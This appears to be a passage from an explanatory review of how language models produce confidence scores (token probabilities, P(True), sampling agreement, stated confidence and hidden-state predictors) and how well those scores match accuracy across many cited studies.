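Of 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation that Ilia and Aziz surveyed, 61 relied on automatic grading, and only 14 of those compared the grader with human judgment. Using a language model as the grader helps only partly if it is given nothing but a list of reference answers, because it can still reject correct answers missing from the list. In a set of answers from older systems, including GPT-4 and ChatGPT, Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect against the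 references were factually correct. Their grader accepts answers that match the references and checks the rest against facts retrieved for the question. Its grades for correct answers averaged 0.082 below full marks, compared with 0.161 to 0.198 below for language-model graders that were given only the references.

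## Where do confidence scores come from?

The five main sources of a language model's confidence score are the token probability of its answer, the probability it gives to "true" after seeing that answer, the agreement among its repeated answers, a number it writes when asked how confident it is, and the output of a separate predictor trained on its internal states.

These methods need different kinds of access to the model. The first two need token probabilities, which most deployed models don't expose, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. Asking for a number or repeating a question takes only the model's text. An internal predictor needs the numbers inside the network, which outsiders can see only if the developer has released the model's weights.

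### The token probability of the answer

Suppose an answer has three tokens (words or parts of words) with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so developers often use the geometric mean (0.71 here) or the plain average (0.73) instead. All three numbers measure how likely the model was to use that wording.

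If a model reasons before answering, someone also has to decide which tokens to count in the score. Ma and colleagues compared the final answer's tokens with those of the whole response, using five open models on three sets of mathematics problems. The answer tokens' probabilities were almost no help in judging whether an answer was correct, because those tokens mostly copy the result of the working, whether it is right or wrong. Qwen3-4B-Instruct got 70.1% of the problems in GSMHard right, and the ECE of its average answer-token probability was 0.298, almost exactly the share it got wrong. That happens when nearly every answer has a score close to 1. The same pattern appears for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B-Thinking on all three sets.

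Averaging over the whole response gave a lower ECE than averaging over the answer tokens in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. Responses that ended in a wrong answer had slightly less probable tokens along the way, and these small differences added up. But some of the low ECEs look like luck. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the whole-response average had an ECE of 0.053 on GSM8K, where the model was right 82.4% of the time, and 0.457 on GSMHard, where it was right 35.0% of the time. These figures imply that the average score was between 0.77 and 0.88 on GSM8K and, if the scores were too high throughout, about 0.81 on GSMHard, so the scores hardly changed even though accuracy fell by more than half.

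### The probability of "true"

To calculate P(True), software shows the model a question with the model's own answer, prompts the model to say whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probabilities of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This score concerns whether the answer is correct, not how probable its wording is. But it is still based on token probabilities, so a general tendency to reply "True" will raise it.

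Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and reported well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice and true/false questions. That result doesn't carry over to every newer model. In tests by Ma and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 32.0% of GSMHard right, and its P(True) scores had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.634. If the scores were too high throughout, they averaged about 0.95.

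The method normally requires the model to process the question and answer again. Ma and colleagues also tried adding the true/false question to the end of the original response. Calibration was about the same, and the model processed 88% fewer tokens.

### Sampling agreement

Sampling agreement requires only the text of the model's answers. Software asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and uses the share in the largest group as the score. If 7 of 10 answers to "What is the capital of France?" mean Paris, whether worded "Paris" or "It's Paris", the score is 0.7.

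The score estimates how likely the model is to give an answer with that meaning. Ten samples give only a rough estimate. If the true share is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14 with ten samples and 0.06 with 50. The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random token choice is. Lowering the temperature usually raises agreement among the samples, even though the model itself is unchanged.

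Grouping can also introduce errors, as Hu and colleagues warn. Suppose seven of ten replies name the same city, four as "Seattle" and three as "Seattle, WA". Software that fails to match the two will report a confidence of 0.4 instead of 0.7.

### Why training on text can produce calibrated agreement

For *base models*, which have only been through the initial training to predict text, agreement of 0.7 often means 70% accuracy, even though this procedure never uses the correct answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, offers an explanation. If agreement differed systematically from accuracy, there would be an easy way to improve the model's text predictions, and training should already have made that improvement.

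Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Take all the questions on which a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, and suppose that answer is right on only 60% of them. The model could lower the probability of every wording of that answer until its share was 0.6, and scale up everything else to fill the gap. Its loss would fall by

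0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.3) ≈ 0.023 per question.

Lowering the common answer's share raises the loss slightly on the 60% of questions where that answer is right, but reduces it by more on the other 40%. If the common answer were right 80% of the time, raising its share would reduce the average loss instead. The average loss is lowest when the share equals the accuracy.

A model can only adjust the probability of an answer one token at a time, starting with the first. In this example, the right adjustment is to multiply the probability of each possible next token by 1 − 0.36g, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Here g is the probability that the model will end up giving its common answer if it writes that token next. If the common answer is Paris, "Paris" as a first word has a g of about 1, so its probability is multiplied by about 0.64. "Rome" has a g of about 0, so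 its multiplier is about 1. "The" could begin either answer, so its g is about 0.7 and its multiplier is about 0.75.

The model therefore has to estimate what its answer will be before writing any of it. This is plausible when the question asks for a capital city, but much less so when it requires a long calculation. The estimate only has to predict the model's own answers, not which answer is correct.

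Nakkiran and colleagues proved part of this account. They showed that agreement is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss, and that a model is nearly calibrated if and only if these adjustments could reduce the loss only slightly. They also proved that a small circuit added to the model could make any of these adjustments if it had access to the values of g.

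The claim that training finds the adjustments is a conjecture. It assumes that training makes every easily learned improvement, which has theoretical support only in a simplified setting. The full claim is that a base model's agreement will be calibrated if the model can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. The test questions must also resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't necessarily expect calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

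They tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two mathematics datasets (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). For each question, they gave the model a prompt with five worked examples and sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

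Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, so a base model that does badly on SimpleQA also tends to give many different answers to the same question.

The most direct test of the conjecture used Qwen2.5 base models in five sizes on GSM8K. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for each model to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's final answers. Calibration tended to be bad where the add-on predicted badly. This supports the proposed mechanism, but it is a correlation across 15 combinations of model and answer style, all from one model family and one question set.

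### What post-training and reasoning change

Most people use models that have had further training, or *post-training*, to follow instructions and produce replies that people or automatic checks rate highly. Rewarding good answers removes the incentive for calibrated agreement. Suppose one answer has a 0.7 chance of being right and the only alternative has a 0.3 chance. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If it always gives the likelier answer, it is right 70% of the time, but its agreement is 1 rather than 0.7.

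Nakkiran and colleagues found that many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. They also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies, still by predicting text, were better calibrated. A version further trained with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse replies, was clearly miscalibrated.

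Step-by-step reasoning made calibration worse even in base models. The theory predicts this, because a model can't predict the result of a calculation it hasn't done. But here the base models were underconfident. If 30 of 50 solutions reach the right number and the rest are spread across different wrong answers, agreement gives a score of 0.6, although the most common answer may be right almost every time on such questions. A score of 0.6 would be good for one solution picked at random. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

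Post-training affects token probabilities too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the probabilities that six open models gave to the letters A to D on MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. It compared each base model to its instruction-tuned version, with and without the chat format that marks the user's and assistant's turns.

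| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no chat format | ECE, tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, tuning raised the error from 0.06 to 0.19, and the chat format raised it further to 0.22. Accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points over the same two steps. The errors cover all four options of each question, so they aren't comparable with errors measured only on the chosen answer.

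### Why a model can agree with itself and be wrong

Repeated answers come from the same model, so they share its mistakes. If the model has learned a common misconception, or favours option C when unsure, asking it 50 times will mostly produce the same error.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 had agreement of at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had similar overall accuracy, but it reached that level of agreement in only 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those. The participants hadn't recorded the exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions and again found that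 GPT-4.1 had higher agreement than mini and equal accuracy. In an exploratory check on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the strongest model was also overconfident. The two smaller Claude models' wrong answers matched GPT's more often than chance would explain, so agreement between different companies' models isn't independent evidence either.

Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers more likely to match. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and off. If a model gives four wrong answers and three are the same, 3 of the 6 pairs match, so the rate is 0.5. Turning reasoning on raised the rate in all ten comparisons across five question sets. For Qwen3-8B on the MATH-500 problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The models made fewer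 mistakes with reasoning on, but the remaining mistakes were more likely to look like consensus.

Token probability can mislead in the same way. Althoubi found that Qwen3-8B's more probable answers were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on. Someone who had checked the score in only one mode would therefore read it backwards in the other.

### Stated confidence

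The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Software adds a question such as "How confident are you, from 0 to 100?", and if the model writes "90", the score is 0.9. This works with any model that produces text, although models tend to give the same few round numbers.

In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues found that the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Newer comparisons have had mixed results. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), Miao and Ungar tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, and found errors of 0.15 to 0.36 for stated confidence and 0.68 to 0.75 for token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the six tuned models in the table above for percentages on MMLU. The errors were 0.41 to 0.71,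 and every model's token probabilities had a smaller error. The MMLU comparison favours token probabilities, because the probabilities of four options can't add up to more than 1, while the models rated each option separately and gave totals far above 100%.

Ding tested three methods on 50 GPQA questions, too few to rank them. For GPT-4.1 mini, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.30 for agreement, 0.32 for stated confidence and 0.39 for P(True). Only 39 of the replies contained a usable stated score.

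Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind found evidence, mainly in Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions, that the model computes a confidence signal as it finishes an answer and retrieves it later if someone asks. The number it states isn't simply a report of the token probabilities. When they copied the model's internal state at the line break just after a low-confidence answer into a run with a high-confidence answer, the model stated lower confidence, even though the text of the question and answer hadn't changed. Blocking attention to the question and answer while the model stated its confidence changed few replies. Blocking attention to the line break changed more, at least with a short prompt.

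Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, whereas the model's internal state at the line break explained 38%. Despite this extra information, the stated score was no better at detecting errors than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75).

A confidence score may partly reflect the model's willingness to stand by its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered questions and stated their confidence, then decided whether to submit or withhold each answer. Stated confidence predicted that decision far better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The decisions were only loosely related to correctness. On SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong answers but also 65% of its right ones, and Gemma 4 31B withheld 17%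 of its wrong answers and 14% of its right ones.

A model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same MMLU answers either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written them, or in the user's turn. Averaged over the six tuned models, confidence was higher in the assistant's turn by 0.16 for P(True), 0.18 for stated percentages and 0.27 for ratings in words such as "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, which may account for some of the effect. For example, the percentage prompt asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

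Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. This lowered the error for nearly every model and method they tried, but the models were still overconfident. Their confidence scores for four mutually exclusive options added up to between 135% and 243% on average, depending on the method.

### Predictors trained on internal states

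At each token, a network computes a long list of numbers called its hidden state. A simple predictor multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum z into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A sum of 0.85 gives a score of 0.70. Researchers fit the weights to graded answers. The other four methods' raw scores have never been compared with correct answers, so this method starts closer to calibration.

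*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a predictor on 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The predictor used the hidden state after a model has finished reasoning but before it writes its answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
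| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The TriviaQA result is unsurprising, because the predictor had learned from graded answers to similar questions. The other three results are more impressive, because accuracy was much lower on those sets and the predictor had seen no graded answers from them. The transfer was only partial on MATH-500, where the scores still ranked answers usefully but no longer worked as probabilities.

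The predictor mainly identifies which questions a model can answer. When Qwen3-14B gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the predictor's AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.65, no better than counting how often each answer appeared. Its score therefore reflects the model's ability to answer the question more than the probability that a particular answer is correct.

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), predictors outperformed stated confidence in all three subject areas tested. Predictors that used hidden states from after the solution was generated generally had lower calibration errors than those that used hidden states from before it.

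Miao and Ungar conclude that models have information about their accuracy in their hidden states but fail to use it when stating their confidence. They compared a predictor of accuracy with a predictor of stated confidence. The weights of each predictor form a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between the two predictors' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They report the same separation in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Pushing the hidden states along a confidence direction changed the models' stated confidence. In Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, for instance, average stated confidence went from 18% at the strongest downward push to 86% at the strongest upward one.

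The near-zero cosine is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. Two predictors with perpendicular weights can also give scores that rise and fall together if their inputs are correlated. Miao and Ungar addressed part of this concern by comparing sets of ten directions for each quantity, and found them about as far apart as random sets. But the results changed when they defined each direction by subtracting the average hidden state for low confidence or accuracy from the average for high. The cosine then reached +0.26 with a prompt that asked only for confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 with one that asked for both confidence and a solution. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning, but they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written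 any reasoning.

A successful predictor also doesn't prove that the model uses the signal. *Not One Belief* (2026) cautions that a predictor can learn the task from its training examples instead of revealing what the hidden states represent. Kumaran and colleagues found information about correctness at positions in the text where changing the hidden state had no effect on Gemma's stated confidence.

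## How often are answers scored 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 correct?

In the tests in the table below, answers that a language model scored 0.9 or higher were correct 70% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. One study also reported much lower figures for two other models, but those figures probably don't measure how often answers were correct. There is less evidence for scores of 0.5 and 0.3 because models seldom give scores that low. In the few measurements available, accuracy ranged from close to the score to about 25 points away from it.

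All the scores in the table are stated confidence. The newest results come from *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark in which models work as agents to answer questions about land change using four decades of satellite images. The others come from the question sets that Dai and Wang used (MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA), Nel's forecasting questions, and a life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues. The last two rows give the average score for a group of answers, so individual answers may have higher or lower scores.

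| Score | Model | Task | Answers with that score | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA | about 2,140 of 3,136 | 79% |
| 0.95 | GPT-5.2 | MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA | about 1,320 of 3,136 | 85% |
| 0.95 | Qwen3-235B | MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA | about 1,610 of 3,136 | 83% |
| 0.90 | Llama 4 Maverick | MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA | about 1,120 of 3,136 | 79% |
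| 0.9 or more | Claude Opus 5.5 | 226 satellite-image questions | 1.9% of runs | 100% |
| 0.9 or more | GPT-6 Astra | 226 satellite-image questions | 45.4% of runs | 98.9% |
| 0.9 or more | GPT-6.1 Sol | 226 satellite-image questions | 54.6% of runs | 97.6% |
| 0.9 or more | Gemini 3 Flash | 226 satellite-image questions | 89.1% of runs | 84.9% |
| 0.9 or more | GPT-6 Luna | 226 satellite-image questions | 20.6% of runs | 80.5% |
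| 0.9 or more | Claude Opus 4.5 | Forecasts of real events | 20 of 300 | 70% |
| 0.55 on average | GPT-6 Luna | Satellite-image questions that need a map | part of the 226 questions | 51% |
| 0.34 on average | 11 models from 2024 and 2025 | Age at death, to within one year | about a quarter of 751 questions per model | 10% |

The perfect result for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from very few answers, since 1.9% of runs is about four for each pass through the 226 questions. The results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol are more impressive, because these models gave high scores to about half their answers, and those answers were almost always right. Gemini 3 Flash gave nearly every answer 0.9 or more, so its high scores did little to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

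Claude Opus 4.5 got 14 of its 20 most confident forecasts right. Those scores averaged 94.6%, but the result is only compatible with a true rate between 48% and 85%. Nel published an accuracy of 33.7% for GPT-5.2's 104 scores of 0.9 or more, and a similarly large gap between confidence and accuracy for DeepSeek-V3.2. The table omits these results because they appear to count "yes" outcomes, as explained earlier. GPT-5.2 was right about 72% of the time when its confidence in its own answer was 0.9 or more.

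In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name who wrote a text and to give a confidence between 0 and 1. When Claude Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 0.25 or more, it named the right author 87% of the time. That group includes every score from 0.25 to 1, so its average score may have been close to 0.87, and the model wasn't necessarily underconfident. Still, someone who ignored all answers scored below 0.5 might discard many correct ones.

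### Average scores from the newest models

The next table compares average stated confidence with accuracy. It lists satellite results separately for questions that a model can answer by calculating from recorded variables and questions that need a map. The chart results come from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), in which models took a short quiz on reading charts and tables. Each model answered 102 items based on 34 questions.

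| Model | Task | Average score | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Satellite, calculation | 0.71 | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Satellite, map | 0.63 | 78.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Satellite, calculation | 0.88 | 94.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Satellite, map | 0.82 | 87.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Satellite, calculation | 0.90 | 94.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Satellite, map | 0.84 | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Satellite, calculation | 0.94 | 91.8% |
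| Gemini 3 Flash | Satellite, map | 0.91 | 66.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Charts | 0.89 | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Charts | 0.98 | 97.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | Charts | 0.89 | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Charts | 0.98 | 84.3% |

Claude Opus 5.5's average score was 23 points below its accuracy on the calculation questions and 16 points below on the map questions. The two GPT-6 models' average scores were 5 to 7 points below their accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash's average score was close to its accuracy on the calculation questions but 25 points too high on the map questions, because its accuracy fell by 26 points while its average score fell by only 3.

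Most of these tasks were easy for the models, so the results don't show that newer models have stopped being overconfident. Sánchez had models search a folder of financial documents for answers hidden among irrelevant files, and their accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 80.5%. He reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of whether models can tell an author's age, found a similar problem. Stated confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. Claude Fable 5's confidence averaged 67.7 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 88.3, with standard deviations of only 7.0 and 5.7. The correlation with correctness was +0.12 for Fable 5 and −0.14 for Gemini, so Gemini tended to be slightly more confident when it was wrong.

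Newer models' confidence closely matched their accuracy on trivia. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.029 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.048 for Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 TriviaQA questions. Measured accuracy was initially 86% and 88%, which made both models look overconfident. The researchers then read every answer marked wrong and corrected the grades, which raised accuracy to 91% and 92%. Each model made only eight or nine real mistakes, too few to show how often answers with lower scores are correct.

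When developers release a model, they publish test results in a *system card*. Tests of overconfidence in these documents do not always use numerical scores. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes one that checks whether the model reads the documentation before it runs an unfamiliar command. Opus 5 did almost perfectly on this test, but the card also describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

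Anthropic also counts correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions on factual questions. Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than its predecessor Opus 4.8's, and its rate of false answers was 6% higher. In a later card, Anthropic similarly found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more wrong answers. These counts measure how readily a model answers, but not how often its answers are correct when it states a confidence of 0.5 or 0.9.

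### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

Michael and colleagues preregistered their analysis and tested 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

That 9-point gap hides large differences between question sets. The next table averages the published figures for the 11 models.

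| Question set | What it asks | Questions | Average score | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 995 | 0.91 | 96% |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 173 | 0.82 | 94% |
| BoolQ | True/false general knowledge | 2,503 | 0.92 | 82% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 86 | 0.84 | 59% |
| LifeEval | Age at death | 751 | 0.61 | 53% |
| HaluEval | Whether a supplied answer is right | 1,790 | 0.69 | 52% |

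The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. The effect depends on how hard the questions are for the particular model. On the LSAT puzzles, o3 got 97% right with an average confidence score of 0.82, while GPT-4o got 36% right with an average of 0.86.

These sets differ in more than difficulty. For example, BoolQ questions have two options, SciQ questions have four, and in HaluEval models judge an answer supplied by someone else. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval to vary the difficulty while keeping the kind of question the same.

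A LifeEval question describes a person by sex and an age they have already reached, such as an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model guesses his age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider margin makes the question easier.

No one needs to find a real man and wait for him to die, because US Social Security life tables supply the true probability. For someone who has reached age a, a guess of k with a margin of r years is right with probability

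p = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r.

Here Sᵢ is the chance of surviving from age a to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who has reached age i dies at that age. Suppose the guess is 78 with a margin of one year. Using illustrative rates, 60% of the men reach 77 and 5% of those die at that age, so 3.0% of all the men die at 77. Of the 57% who reach 78, 5.5% die at that age, which adds 3.1%. Of the 53.9% who reach 79, 6% die at that age, which adds 3.2%. The guess therefore has about a 9.4% chance of being right.

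LifeEval gives the probability that each answer is correct, which removes much of the noise of an ordinary test. An ordinary question shows only whether one answer was right, so estimating a probability takes many answers.

With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their stated confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. The true chance rose by 82 points between the two conditions, while stated confidence rose by only 46.

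The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average, and every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was right at least 53% of the time, so bad guesses weren't the cause. But their average confidence ranged from 50% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 80% for Claude Haiku 3.

Michael and colleagues also calculated how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that a model's confidence falls as fast as the question gets harder, and a slope of 1 means roughly that its confidence doesn't fall at all. The slope averaged 0.17 for the five models sold as reasoning models and 0.73 for the six others. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with the margin of error.

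Some models may have memorised the life tables. An automated judge found strong evidence of this in over 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. But it found almost none for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had a slope of 0.18. The hard-easy effect also remained when the analysis excluded every answer with any sign of memorisation, although that left only 35 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36 from o3.

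### How noise alone flattens a calibration curve

Random errors in the scores can produce much of this pattern, even if a model isn't generally overconfident. For example, half of a set of 100 answers might have a 0.9 chance of being correct, and the other half a 0.2 chance. The score might match an answer's true chance 80% of the time and equal the other value 20% of the time.

Fifty answers will then have a score of 0.9. Forty of them really have a 0.9 chance of being correct, so on average 36 of those are correct. The other ten have a 0.2 chance, so on average 2 of those are correct. That makes 38 correct answers out of 50, or 76%. Of the 50 answers scored 0.2, 40 really have a 0.2 chance and yield 8 correct answers on average, while the other ten have a 0.9 chance and yield 9. That makes 17 out of 50, or 34%.

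The average score of 0.55 matches the base accuracy of 55%, so the scores aren't too high or too low overall. But the calibration curve now runs from 34% to 76% instead of 20% to 90%. It is flatter because some answers are in the wrong group, which lowers the high group's accuracy and raises the low group's.

If we group the same answers by their true chance of being correct instead, we get the hard-easy effect, in which scores are too low for easy answers and too high for hard ones. The easy answers, with a true chance of 0.9, have an average score of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The hard ones, with a true chance of 0.2, average 0.34.

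Whether a test shows overconfidence then depends on its mix of questions. If 80% of the questions are hard, the average score is 0.42 and accuracy is 34%, so the scoring process looks overconfident by 8 points. If 80% are easy, the average score is 0.68 and accuracy is 76%, so the same process looks underconfident by 8 points.

Stated confidence contains noise. Meyer and colleagues kept the trivia answers fixed and asked the two models for their confidence again in different words. In one prompt they asked for the probability that the answer was correct, and in the other they asked for the probability that it was incorrect and subtracted it from 1. The scores moved by an average of 0.04 to 0.08, depending on the model and the prompt, and the scores for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

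A model that always states the same score will also show the hard-easy effect, even without noise. Claude Haiku 3's behaviour on LifeEval looks more like this. In both cases, the effect arises because the score changes too little when the chance of being right changes.

### Why so many scores are 90, 95 or 100

A model uses a few numbers for most of its stated scores, and those numbers differ between models. In Dai and Wang's tests, the most common score was 100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (68% of its answers), 95 for GPT-5.2 (42%) and 90 for the two Llama 4 models.

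The scores these models gave most often were all too high. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it scored 100, and GPT-5.2 on 85% of those it scored 95. Qwen3-30B, the smallest of the six main models, also gave 100 most often and was right on only 71% of those answers.

These accuracy figures may be unreliable because some of the published numbers contradict each other. Gemini was right on 83% of the MMLU answers it scored 100 and on 82% of all its MMLU answers, so an answer scored 100 was barely more likely to be right than its average answer. Even if its lower scores had ranked the remaining answers perfectly, its AUROC couldn't have been above about 0.65 on any of the three question sets, but Dai and Wang report an average of 0.79.

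Two other results are odd. For all six models, accuracy at the favourite score falls by exactly 4 points from MMLU to GSM8K, and by exactly 4 more from GSM8K to TruthfulQA, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the measurements were independent. GPT-5.2's reported accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is 78%, below the 82% that Ma and colleagues measured for the much smaller and older Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Grading errors could explain the low accuracy, and would also make the models look more overconfident than they were.

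Scores also cluster on LifeEval, even though the true probabilities on this test vary smoothly. The six models not sold as reasoning models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers. Reasoning models did so in 61%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in only 18%, so clustering isn't inevitable, at least when a question invites a calculation.

Dai and Wang suggest that models output round numbers more often because these are common in training text. They found that when Llama 4 Maverick wrote its score on a 0-to-100 scale, multiples of five had 92% of the combined probability of the five most likely tokens. Even when tokens were chosen more randomly, at temperature 1, 88% of GPT-5.2's scores were multiples of five.

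Scores that cluster near the top of the scale can also look more informative than they are. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that plots of averages can then look encouraging even though individual scores provide little information. If nearly every answer is scored 0.95, the scores tell a reader at most how accurate the model is in general.

### Does a different scale help?

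Dai and Wang asked for the same judgements on scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, then converted every score to a 0-to-1 scale. Their main measure, the M-ratio, compares how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well the model does the task. A value of 0 means the confidence scores carry no information about correctness, and 1 means they carry all the information the model used to answer.

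All seven models in this comparison, the six main ones and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, did best with the 0–20 scale and worst with the 0–5 scale. Switching from the 0–100 scale to the 0–20 scale raised the M-ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick, and from 0.71 to 0.79 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For GPT-5.2 and Maverick, the gain on MMLU was the same at three temperatures.

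Part of this advantage may come from how the study measured it. The M-ratio requires a cut-off between high and low confidence, which Dai and Wang set at 0.9 and then at 0.95. Five scores exceed 0.95 on the 0-to-100 scale (96 to 100), but only the maximum does on the 0-to-20 scale. Changing the scale therefore changes which answers count as high-confidence, even if the model's judgement stays the same.

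The gain in calibration also depends on how the answers are binned. With ten bins of equal width, Maverick's ECE on MMLU was 0.115 on the 0-to-100 scale and 0.082 on the 0-to-20 scale. With ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, the two were nearly the same, at 0.078 and 0.075. Given this and the contradictions in the accuracy figures, the 0-to-20 scale is worth testing on a new system before adopting it.

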